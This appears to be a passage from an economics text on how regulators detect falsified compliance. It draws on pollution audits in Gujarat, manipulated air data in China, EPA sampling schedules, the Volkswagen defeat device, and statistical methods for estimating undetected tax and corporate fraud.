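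Perez-Richet and Skreta find that if the inspector has some means of detecting falsification, the test should discourage it by lowering the value of the grades that falsifiers obtain. This requires more grades than a test without detection would need. An emissions test might, for example, have a provisional pass for cars whose results look suspicious. A manufacturer that falsified its results would then risk getting only the provisional pass, even if the regulator could not prove the falsification.

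## Pollution inspections: self-reports, private auditors and automatic monitors

Inspectors need to know how much falsification there is before they can correct for it. Tax and fraud inspectors can rarely find out, because the evader often wrote the only record of what happened. Pollution is easier to check because a satellite, a surprise re-test or instruments in the boot of a car can measure what a plant, a city or a car really emits. Researchers can then compare the result with what the inspector saw.

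### Harrington's puzzle

In the 1980s, US pollution control seemed to contradict Becker's condition. Inspectors rarely visited most plants and seldom fined the violators they found, yet most plants appeared to comply most of the time. The economist Winston Harrington described this puzzle in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) and proposed that inspectors get more compliance from small fines by treating plants according to their record.

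Suppose a plant saves 30 a month by violating, inspections always detect violations, and the law caps the penalty at 20. Even if inspected every month, the plant would always violate and keep 10 a month after the fine. Now suppose the inspector has a 50 per cent chance of visiting a plant in good standing each month, and puts violators on a watch list instead of fining them. It visits plants on the list every month, fines any violation 20, and removes a plant after three consecutive clean months. The plant does best to violate while in good standing, which lasts two months on average, and then comply for three. It complies 60 per cent of the time, never pays a fine, and gains an average of 12 a month, compared with 10 if it always violated.

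Even with the watch list, the plant can always secure 10 a month by violating, so no rule with the same cap can make it comply more than two thirds of the time. The inspector also visits in 80 per cent of months, so the example explains rare fines better than rare visits. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, modelled how US regulators escalate against repeat offenders and estimated that pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher if fines no longer depended on a plant's record.

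Heyes and Rickman (1999) argued instead in *Regulatory Dealing* that an agency that deals with a company at several sites can overlook one violation in return for compliance elsewhere. Suppose a company can clean up one plant for 15 and another for 30, and the expected penalty is 10 at each. If the agency enforces the rule at both, the company violates at both. If the agency offers to ignore the second plant in return for compliance at the first, the company cleans up the first, spending 15 to avoid expected penalties of 20. An outsider would see a known violation go unpunished, and more compliance than the fines seem to justify.

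Other economists doubted that there was a puzzle. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, found in Norwegian inspection records that minor violations were common and serious ones rare. The regulator let minor violations pass but made credible threats against serious violators, which is roughly what Becker's condition would predict. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine at a US pulp or paper mill cut violations among all such mills in the state by about two thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took notice.

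However, those mills reported their own discharges, and much of the other evidence for high compliance also comes from the plants. Actual compliance may therefore be lower than the reported rates behind Harrington's puzzle.

### Auditors whom the plant chooses and pays

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator, but the plant chooses and pays the auditor. The regulator can close a plant that submits no audit and disqualify an auditor who files false readings.

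Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the usual system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges re-tested 20 per cent of these auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-tests. The most accurate half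 earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also re-tested a sample of plants audited under the usual system. For airborne dust and soot, auditors had reported only 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look too good.

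| Share of dust and soot readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors | Re-tests |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The re-tests show that the cluster just below the threshold did not arise mainly from plants cleaning up exactly as much as they had to, because the plants' measured emissions did not cluster in the same way. The re-tests also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so auditors who invented safe readings hid low emissions as well as high ones.

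Across all pollutants, about 44 per cent of re-test readings exceeded the limits under the usual system, and auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant, which implies a detection rate of roughly 35 per cent. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about four fifths. If the true share of violations was similar in both groups, the detection rate rose to nearly 90 per cent.

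Some audit firms worked under the old and reformed systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants that did not choose or pay it. The reform therefore did not work by attracting more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues cannot say which part of the reform mattered most, because they introduced most of it as one package. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, but there was no control group for that change alone.

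Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap a few extreme readings.

The regulator's use of penalties explains the pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found a plant less than 50 per cent over a limit, but in over 70 per cent of cases where the plant was at more than ten times the limit. The reform raised the detection rate and made the signal reflect true conduct more accurately, but it didn't change the penalties, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little from an honest audit.

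A second experiment in Gujarat, run at the same time, increased the frequency of inspections instead. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports that treated plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited, but their average emissions did not fall significantly. The regulator already sent its own inspectors to the plants it suspected most, so the extra visits found few extreme polluters and led to few costly penalties. Becker's condition treats a higher q and a higher d as equivalent, but in Gujarat the additional detections from more visits carried small penalties, while better audits exposed plants that faced large ones.

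Duflo and colleagues estimate the gross cost of the audit reform at about 1,300 US dollars per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at 7,300, though they call these figures tentative. They also warn that the engineers who did the re-tests might start colluding with auditors if the system lasted longer than two years.

### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

In China in the 2000s, the evaders were often city governments. The central government graded 113 cities partly on how many "blue-sky days" they reported, meaning days with an air pollution index of 100 or lower. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automatic instruments scored zero for air quality if fewer than 30 per cent of its days qualified, the full 20 points if at least 85 per cent did, and a proportional score in between. Between those thresholds, each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point, whether the city had cut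 the index from 300 to 100 or an official had changed a reading of 101 to 100.

Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested for such changes using confidential daily data for 2001 to 2010. A city that closes factories or bans cars before a deadline may get more days below the cutoff, but it cannot control the weather well enough to produce a sudden break exactly at the cutoff. About half of the cities had such a break in their data for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across). Ghanem and Zhang found none for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom determined whether a day qualified.

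The researchers had no independent measure of pollution, so they compared pairs of cities with similar visibility and weather. Suspicious reports were more common on clear, still days. Low reported pollution is believable on a clear day, and without wind the pollution does not disperse by itself. The evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with officials adjusting figures when the public was least likely to notice.

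The data also looked more suspicious when the stakes were higher. From 2003, a city needed blue skies on 80 per cent of days to qualify for a national award. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* finds a larger break at the blue-sky cutoff after that change, using data from 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that manipulation accounted for between 4 and 16.8 per cent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year.

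These estimates cover only changes near the cutoff. The central government later automated the reporting as well, so local officials no longer handled the readings before publication. Cities switched on different days, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after each switch. Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher. True pollution had no reason to jump on the day a city changed its monitors, so the earlier reports had probably been about a quarter too low. Better instruments could explain some of the jump, but Greenstone and colleagues also found that under-reporting had been greater in poorer and more polluted cities, which instrument error would not obviously explain.

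Automation both made concealment harder and strengthened the correlation between the signal and true conduct. An official who could once change a figure at a desk now had to tamper with a monitor. Residents' online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch, so the false figures had probably led people to protect themselves too little.

### Coal plants under a tighter limit

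Automatic monitors in the chimneys of Chinese power plants did not end falsification. From 2007 China required its larger polluters to install them, and by the end of 2013 more than 14,000 firms had to publish hourly readings. Existing coal plants had to meet a new limit on sulphur dioxide by July 2014. The limit dropped from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most regions, and to 50 in "key" regions, which were more polluted and more populous.

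Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the chimney readings with NASA satellite measurements of the air within 35 kilometres of each plant. They included only plants that made up at least half of the local coal-fired capacity, so that emissions from other power stations would not distort the comparison. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

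| Region | New limit | Change in plants' readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 50 | −40% | No change |

The satellite should record a smaller fall than the chimney monitors, because it picks up sulphur dioxide from every source in the area. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70 per cent of local capacity, the two measures fell by nearly the same amount outside the key regions. In the key regions, the plants reported the largest fall and the satellite recorded none. That comparison rests on few plants, and the satellite data are consistent with a true fall of up to about 17 per cent, but not with one as large as the plants reported.

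Plants in the key regions also reported much higher compliance after gaps of a few weeks in which they sent no data and said their pollution controls were not working properly. Elsewhere, reported compliance changed little after such gaps. Karplus and colleagues consider falsification plausible but not proven. Plants might instead have shifted production to boilers without monitors.

Plants concealed some violations and openly reported others. In the key regions, plants' own readings had nearly always met the old limit, but after the deadline they met the new one only about half the time. A plant may have to rebuild its equipment to meet a limit of 50, and some evidently preferred to report that they had missed it.

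The new limit raised the gain from violating. In the three-regime model, violating and hiding it costs the plant 26.1 at a penalty of 100. If a tighter limit raises the cost of compliance from 20 to 30, the plant switches from complying to hiding, even with the same inspection and penalty. China's penalties made this worse, because the penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the one for exceeding the limit. Stanley's scheme would have made the penalty for falsifying data the higher of the two.

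### Measuring one day in six

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether each county meets national limits on particles in outdoor air. A county that fails faces stricter permits and more inspections for its factories, and its state may lose federal money for roads. State and local agencies run the monitors, so the governments that would suffer from a bad result also collect the data.

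Many monitors take a sample only one day in six, because someone has to change the filter and send it to a laboratory. According to EPA figures from 1993, sampling on this schedule costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling dates a year in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings of airborne particles from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on sampling days with pollution on the other five days. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so the averages should be the same. Around monitors that sampled one day in six, pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on sampling days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution was close to the limit, and it almost disappeared when the air had been clean. There was no gap near sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared where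 the EPA retired a monitor.

A small difference in pollution between sampling days and other days can decide whether a county meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and a county's air contains 15.3 on ordinary days and 7 per cent less on sampling days. The monitor records 14.2 and the county passes, although its average over all days is 15.1.

Local governments seem to have helped lower pollution on sampling days. Zou studied public warnings that asked residents of 346 cities and metropolitan areas to drive less or otherwise reduce pollution. Cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue a warning on a sampling day. Large gaps in pollution between sampling days and other days were also more common in places with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below capacity and can therefore choose when to produce.

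The schedule sets inspections for one day in six, but polluters know which day it will be. The air is cleaner on that day, so the readings are not false. They mislead only because the EPA treats the sampling day as typical.

The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, returned to the question in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). It used estimates of fine particles that combine satellite, weather and ground data for 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9 per cent higher on days without sampling at sites that sampled one day in three. The results were inconclusive for sites that sampled one day in six, the schedule Zou studied.

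The EPA Office of Inspector General also checked sites individually. Of 423 sites that did not sample daily, 151 had significantly worse air on the days they did not sample. Chance would explain only a small number of these, though some other sites had cleaner air on unsampled days. About 18 per cent of the 151 sites would have gone from passing to failing if the EPA had counted the pollution on unsampled days. The office stressed that its analysis did not show malicious behaviour at any particular site.

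A September 2025 report recommended that the EPA stop publishing the sampling schedule and share it only with state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories. The EPA agreed and had already done so by the time the report came out. This should make it harder for factories to time their emissions. It does less to stop local governments from timing their pollution warnings, because their own agencies still know the dates. Zou found that these warnings were more common on sampling days. Daily sampling would remove the need for a schedule but cost roughly twice as much per site.

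### Monitors that stop on bad days

Monitors scheduled to run every day still miss some days because they break down, need maintenance or someone chooses to switch them off. The inspector general's office found pollution about 4 per cent higher on days when these monitors were off.

In September 2013, allies of New Jersey's governor closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge, causing five days of traffic jams. An air monitor on a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in about a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment fault. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) checked whether the same monitor tended to stop when officials expected bad air.

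Researchers compared how often a Jersey City monitor produced data on normal days and on days with pollution alerts, which local governments issue from their own forecasts. On a normal day the monitor had an 88 per cent chance of producing data. On the 21 days with alerts between 2007 and 2014, that chance was 28 percentage points lower. The researchers then repeated the test for 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. Because a test of so many monitors will turn up some suspicious ones by luck, they compared each result with what they would have found if the alerts had fallen on random dates.

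Suspicious monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas, although the test did not consider location. They were also more common in counties that already exceeded the national limits. Mu and colleagues estimated pollution on the missing days from nearby monitors and atmospheric models. At the suspicious monitors, high-pollution days were more frequent among the missing days than among the recorded ones, while at other monitors the two rates looked similar.

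EPA officials suggested that local agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for an expected pollution episode, without any intent to hide pollution. That could explain some of the timing, but it would bias the data just as much, and it does not explain why the pattern was more common in counties that had failed to meet the limits.

The rules leave plenty of room for selective gaps, since a monitor may typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter. Suppose the air contains 12 micrograms on 75% of days and 26 on the rest. The true average is 15.5, above a limit of 15, but a monitor that missed all the high-pollution days would report an average of 12.

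### A car that recognised the test

US regulators approved new cars after a laboratory test on rollers that followed a published pattern of speeds. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected this test. According to the EPA's 2015 notice of violation, the software checked whether the steering wheel was turning, along with the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

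Running the emissions controls fully all the time would have worn out parts. According to facts Volkswagen agreed with US prosecutors in 2017, some cars mistakenly stayed in test mode on the road, and their exhaust systems began to fail. Engineers responded by making the software better at recognising the test.

Concealment cost very little because one piece of software served millions of cars. In the plant model, when concealment costs so little, only an enormous penalty makes firms comply. Testing more cars in the same laboratory would not have helped, because that test had almost no chance of detecting the cheating.

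Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on public roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it. Volkswagen recalled cars and updated their software, but Californian regulators retested them and still found excess emissions. The company admitted installing the device in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

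The road test worked because it removed the cues that the software relied on. A car can still behave differently if it detects other signs of an inspection, so regulators need to vary the conditions and keep some of them secret. The European Union added road tests with portable instruments to its approval process in 2017. Zou compares the American counties to this case, since in both the measured pollution was lower than normal and the inspector took it for normal. The gap was much smaller in the counties, where the air was a few per cent cleaner on test days.

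### What automatic monitors change and what they leave open

An automatic monitor measures pollution continuously, so an evader cannot wait for the inspector to leave before polluting. Its readings are also harder to fabricate. Both changes can greatly raise the probability of detection, as the jump in China's PM10 figures suggests. But the inspector then depends on the machine and whoever maintains it.

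An automatic monitor needs regular calibration against a gas of known concentration. If someone sets it to read 10 per cent low, a chimney that emits 55 against a limit of 50 will be recorded at 49.5 every hour of the year. The bias affects all the data, not just the results of one visit, as it would with a biased inspector. Early studies of China's chimney monitors, cited by Karplus and colleagues, found that local regulators took too little part in the first performance tests and could not inspect enough sites. US power plants must also compare their monitors periodically with an independent measurement, but they usually hire the testing company themselves. Gujarat's random assignment and re-tests would suit this arrangement too.

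An accurate monitor can still miss pollution if it is placed where the air is clean. US states choose where to place many of their outdoor monitors, and Mu and colleagues cite research that found they chose locations strategically. Emissions from a power plant can likewise be missed if one of its chimneys has no monitor. Satellites cover places without monitors, but NASA's sulphur dioxide readings are too coarse to separate neighbouring plants.

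Evaders can tamper with a monitor's readings by changing the air that reaches it, without touching the machine itself. In 2018 a court in the Chinese city of Linfen convicted 16 people, including a former head of the city's environmental bureau, of interfering with six state-run air monitors. They had blocked the inlets or sprayed water around them about a hundred times in a year. This takes more people and leaves more evidence than changing a number in a report. Comparing readings from different monitors can point to possible problems but can't prove tampering, because some difference is natural between monitors in different parts of a city. *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021) describes a study by Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann that found significant differences between local government stations and monitors at US embassies and consulates.

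The EPA ignores days with missing data when it judges a county's air, which in effect assumes they were average. An inspector can instead fill the gaps with estimates. Mu and colleagues found that a weighted average of nearby monitors explained 81 per cent of the variation in fine-particle levels but could fill only 39 per cent of the gaps. Models that include satellite data could fill them all.

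A harsher rule gives operators a reason to avoid gaps. Zou described one in an interview with Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. In the US Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants, the EPA replaces missing readings with a recent maximum if too many are missing. In the example with readings of 12 and 26, if the monitor stopped on the bad days, the EPA would record 26 for each of them and the operator would gain nothing, while if it stopped on a good day, the reported average would rise. The EPA does not need to prove why the monitor stopped. Zou says the programme's data are very complete.

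The rule suits a power plant better than a county because a plant can repair its own monitor and bears the penalty for its own missing data. A county-wide penalty for a broken monitor would fall on factories that had nothing to do with it. For outdoor monitors, neutral estimates of missing readings and regular screening against satellite data may be fairer. The EPA has agreed to introduce such screening.

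Accurate monitoring also needs consequences for plants that pollute. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 317 plants in Surat, all of which had to install automatic monitors. Randomly selected plants had to hold a tradable permit for each unit of particles they emitted, while the rest stayed under the existing limits. The plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less. Both groups had the same kind of monitor, so the difference came from the consequences attached to the readings.

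## Estimating the true rate of violation

Tax and fraud inspectors rarely have independent measurements like those available for pollution, so they have to use their own findings to estimate how much they missed.

Suppose an inspector visits 1,000 randomly chosen plants and finds 40 violations. If false positives are rare, then

share found ≈ v × d

where v is the violation rate and d the detection rate. The inspector's 4 per cent could mean that 5 per cent of plants violate and the inspector catches most of them, or that 40 per cent violate and the inspector catches one in ten. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* describes the same difficulty for anyone who sees only the detections, and neither the effort behind them nor the misconduct itself.

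Trends are just as ambiguous. If the inspector finds 20 violations the next year, the plants may have behaved better or hidden better.

### Correcting for known error rates

Doctors face this problem when they screen a population with an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave the correction. In the notation used here, where a is the false positive rate, an inspector flags some violators and some parties that comply:

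share flagged = v·d + (1 − v)·a

Solving for the violation rate gives

v = (share flagged − a)/(d − a)

If the inspector flags 6 per cent of plants, with a detection rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.02, the violation rate is (0.06 − 0.02)/(0.5 − 0.02), or 8.3 per cent. Out of 1,000 plants, 83 violate. The inspector flags 42 of those, along with 18 that comply.

Suppose the plants learn to hide violations and the detection rate halves to 0.25, while their conduct stays the same. The inspector flags 21 violators and the same 18 innocent plants, or 3.9 per cent in all. If it still assumes a detection rate of 0.5, it will estimate the violation rate at 4 per cent and conclude that violations have halved.

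The result depends heavily on the error rates. The table shows what a flagged share of 6 per cent implies under different assumptions.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Implied violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 4.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 5.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 17.4% |

When violations are rare, a mistake of two percentage points in the false positive rate can matter as much as a large mistake in the detection rate. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 inspections, the flagged share of 6 per cent has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Dividing by 0.48 widens this to 3.1 points, so the true rate could be from about 5 to 11 per cent even if the inspector knows both error rates exactly.

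If the flagged share is below the false positive rate, the formula gives a negative violation rate. If d equals a, it gives no answer, because the inspection is no better than chance. According to a guide from the Bristol Vaccine Centre, exact error rates are very hard to obtain in practice. An inspector could plant some violations and count how many its staff find, but the result would apply to real violations only if evaders hide them no better than the inspector hid the planted ones.

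### What a clean record shows

An inspector who finds nothing in 300 random audits has not shown that everyone complies. If each audit uncovers a violation with probability vd, and false positives never occur, the chance of 300 clean audits is

(1 − vd)^300

Suppose an inspector carries out 300 random audits and finds no violations. If v is the violation rate and d is the proportion of violations that audits detect, the probability of this result is (1 − vd)^300. This probability falls to 5 per cent when vd is about 1 per cent, so the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that vd is no higher. If the audits detect every violation, the same limit applies to v. If they detect a quarter of violations, v could be as high as 4 per cent, and the inspector would need 1,200 clean audits to lower the limit to 1 per cent. In general, when audits find no violations, the upper limit on v is about 3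 divided by the product of the number of audits and the detection rate.

If nobody knows the detection rate, a clean record puts no upper limit on the true rate of violation. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, passed laboratory emissions tests for years.

Repeated visits to the same plant can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a quarter of plants violate and a visit detects half of the violations. After one clean visit, the chance that a plant is violating falls from 25 to 14 per cent. If each further visit independently has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, five clean visits bring it down to 1 per cent. But the average detection rate would also be 50 per cent if half the violators were always caught and the other half hid perfectly. In that case the chance stays at 14 per cent however many clean visits follow.

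### Random audits

Inspectors usually go where they expect to find violations, so the parties they visit are not typical. To measure the overall rate, a tax authority can instead choose returns at random, audit each one thoroughly and scale the results up to the whole population. It can include extra returns from a small group, such as very high earners, as long as it gives each of those returns less weight in the total. The method works only if the audits find every violation or the authority knows how much they miss.

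The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs a programme of this kind. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, combined its random audits for 2006 to 2013, which covered 105,167 taxpayers. The auditors found that taxpayers had failed to report 4 per cent of their true income. About half of the missing income belonged to sole proprietors, people who run a business in their own name, who had left out 37 per cent of their business income. Auditors found little missing from wages, which employers report separately.

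Official estimates for the same period put unreported income at 11 per cent, which includes an IRS allowance for what its auditors missed. By that estimate, the audits found only about a third of the unreported income. Estimates of the US *tax gap*, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay, depend heavily on this allowance. The Treasury estimated the 2019 gap at 600 billion dollars, according to Chicago Policy Review's *How the Top 1% Evade Taxes* (2021).

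### Using differences between examiners

The allowance comes from a method named after Feinstein's *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). It models violation and detection together, and estimates detection using differences in how much examiners find.

Suppose two examiners each audit a random half of the same pile of returns. The first finds evasion in 30 per cent of her returns and the second in 20 per cent. The returns are alike, so the second examiner must be missing at least a third of the evasion. But we can't tell from the comparison how much the first examiner misses. If she finds everything, 30 per cent of taxpayers evade, but if she finds only half, 60 per cent do.

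To estimate the overall level of evasion, the analyst has to assume more about how evasion and detection vary. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, estimated it from US audits from 1982 and 1985 using two equations. The first gives each taxpayer a propensity to evade, which depends on income, tax rate, other personal characteristics and chance. If the propensity is positive, the taxpayer hides that amount, and otherwise hides nothing. The second gives a detection value, which depends on the examiner, the complexity of the return and chance. If this value is between 0 and 1, it is the fraction of the evasion that the examiner finds. The examiner finds all of it if the value is above 1 and none if it is below 0.

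A return on which the examiner found nothing can arise in two ways:

P(nothing found) = P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(examiner misses all of it)

If an examiner found 1,000 dollars hidden on a return, the true hidden amount could be 1,000 dollars, 2,000 dollars of which the examiner found half, or any other larger amount. The method adds up the probabilities of these possibilities for each return and chooses the coefficients that make the full set of audit results most likely.

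In each year, 43 examiners had handled enough cases (at least 15) for Feinstein to estimate their individual detection rates. The rates differed widely, and differences in detection explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did. The average examiner found about half of the evasion. For 1985, Feinstein estimated that detected evasion had to be multiplied by 1.96 to get total evasion, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.49. The multipliers gave an estimated tax gap of 63.4 billion dollars for 1982 and 83.7 billion for 1987, both very close to the IRS's earlier figures.

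The estimated differences between examiners' detection rates are more reliable than the estimated average rate. The average depends partly on assuming that the random terms in both equations are normally distributed, and Feinstein warned readers to treat the absolute detection rates with caution. The model also assumes that examiners never report evasion that did not happen. And if an office gives its worst cases to its best examiners, a simple comparison will make those examiners look even better at detection than they are, because their taxpayers evaded more.

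### Two independent inspectors

If two inspectors check the same plants without consulting each other, we can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many violations both missed. Ecologists call this method *capture-recapture* and use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

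Suppose the first inspector finds 60 violations and the second finds 50, with 30 in both lists. The second inspector found 30 of the first one's 60, which suggests a detection rate of 0.5. If 50 violations are half of the total, the total is 100:

total = 60 × 50/30 = 100

Between them the inspectors found 80 different violations, so they both missed about 20.

The calculation assumes that a violation found by one inspector is just as likely as any other to be found by the second. If both inspectors notice the same obvious violations, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if they divide the work, with one checking chimneys and the other drains, because their lists then overlap too little.

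Someone also has to confirm each finding, because false findings inflate the estimate. If each inspector also wrongly reports 10 innocent plants, and the two never pick the same one, the formula gives 70 × 60/30, or 140 violations instead of 100. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, studied the medical version, in which doctors confirm the diagnosis only for patients with at least one positive test. Patients whom both tests miss are never checked, so the doctors have to infer their number.

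### A sudden rise in detection

An event outside the violators' control can raise the detection rate for some of them and leave it unchanged for others. If both groups had violated equally often before the event, the extra violations detected in the first group are ones that inspectors normally miss.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal was such an event. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had a strong reason to look for problems they might later be blamed for, and journalists and investors were also suspicious. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares 353 large companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that it had not. It counts only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the companies had started them without knowing that scrutiny would increase.

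If the new scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, then

normal detection rate = share caught at other companies/share caught at Andersen's former clients

The published figures imply that auditors exposed 14 frauds at the other companies (0.6 per cent) and 7 at Andersen's former clients (2 per cent), which gives a detection rate of 0.29. For accounts that companies had to correct for more than clerical errors, the implied counts are 117 (4.9 per cent) and 51 (14.4 per cent), which gives a rate of 0.34. Combining the two estimates gives 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45.

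In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4 per cent of large US companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives about 10 per cent, with an interval of 7 to 14 per cent. The same calculation suggests that 41 per cent were misstating their accounts in ways beyond clerical error. "Fraud" here includes allegations that companies settled out of court, without a judge ruling on whether they meant to deceive anyone.

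Dyck and colleagues describe 10 per cent as a lower bound, because the new auditors probably missed some frauds too. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be 0.27 and about 13 per cent of companies would be committing fraud.

But this bound holds only if Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. If they had been 1.5 times as likely, the detection rate would be 0.5 and about 7 per cent of companies would be committing fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of such a difference in eight measures of fraud for 1998 to 2000. Between 2004 and 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, the differences between the two groups were small enough to be due to chance.

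The result for frauds exposed by auditors is fragile because it rests on few cases. When Dyck and colleagues leave out communications and transport companies, the detection rate doubles from 0.29 to 0.59, while the rate for corrected accounts hardly changes. For their main figure, they also apply a detection rate for accounting problems to securities fraud in general. The detection rate estimated for securities fraud itself is 0.47, which would imply that 7 per cent of companies commit it. They think 0.47 is too high, since a new auditor is unlikely to discover something like secret price-fixing. The 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* had estimated that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one company in seven was committing fraud.

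Other methods give both similar and very different estimates. Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) studied 3,297 US companies that went public between 1995 and 2005. Like Feinstein, they used one equation for committing the violation and another for its detection, and they found that companies start more frauds during booms. Dyck and colleagues inferred from a graph that the model implies 10 to 15 per cent of the companies committed fraud. They also cite Zakolyukina (2018), whose model implies that 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that the detection rate is only 6 per cent. Multiplying the two gives about 4 per cent, close to the 3.4 per cent of companies with known securities frauds. The two studies measure different kinds of misconduct, but the comparison suggests that very different violation rates can fit a similar number of detected cases.

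### Violations that no inspector can see

All four methods use the violations that somebody found to estimate how many inspectors missed, so they leave out any violation that nobody could find. Suppose half of all violations in the two-inspector example are invisible to both inspectors. The lists would still contain 60 and 50 violations with 30 in common, and the formula would still give 100, but the true total would be 200.

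Violations that are merely hard to find cause the same problem. Suppose 50 out of 200 violations are easy to find, and each inspector finds 90 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the other 150. Each inspector then finds 60 violations, 42 of which the other also finds, and the formula gives an estimate of 86 instead of 200. Adding inspectors with the same training and equipment would not help much. Comparing examiners fails for the same reason if even the best of them cannot detect a certain kind of evasion. Using a sudden rise in scrutiny also fails if the new auditors use the old methods.

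For example, some US companies pretended to have granted share options to their executives on an earlier day, when the share price was lower, which made the options more valuable. Dyck and colleagues say that nobody outside these companies understood the practice before 2005, so there was little threat of detection. Researchers later found that, between 1996 and 2005, executives or directors at 12 per cent of public companies had received options on the day of the month with the lowest share price. The timing of some of those grants may have been luck, but the new auditors of 2002 would not have known to look for the pattern.

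The random tax audits similarly tended to miss evasion by the very rich. They found unreported income equal to 4 to 5 per cent of true income for most of the population, but only 0.6 per cent for the top 0.01 per cent of earners. UNC Tax Center's *New research suggests IRS underestimates tax evasion by wealthiest filers* explains that earlier estimates assumed random audits, once adjusted for the auditors' skill, found nearly all evasion or missed it equally at every income.

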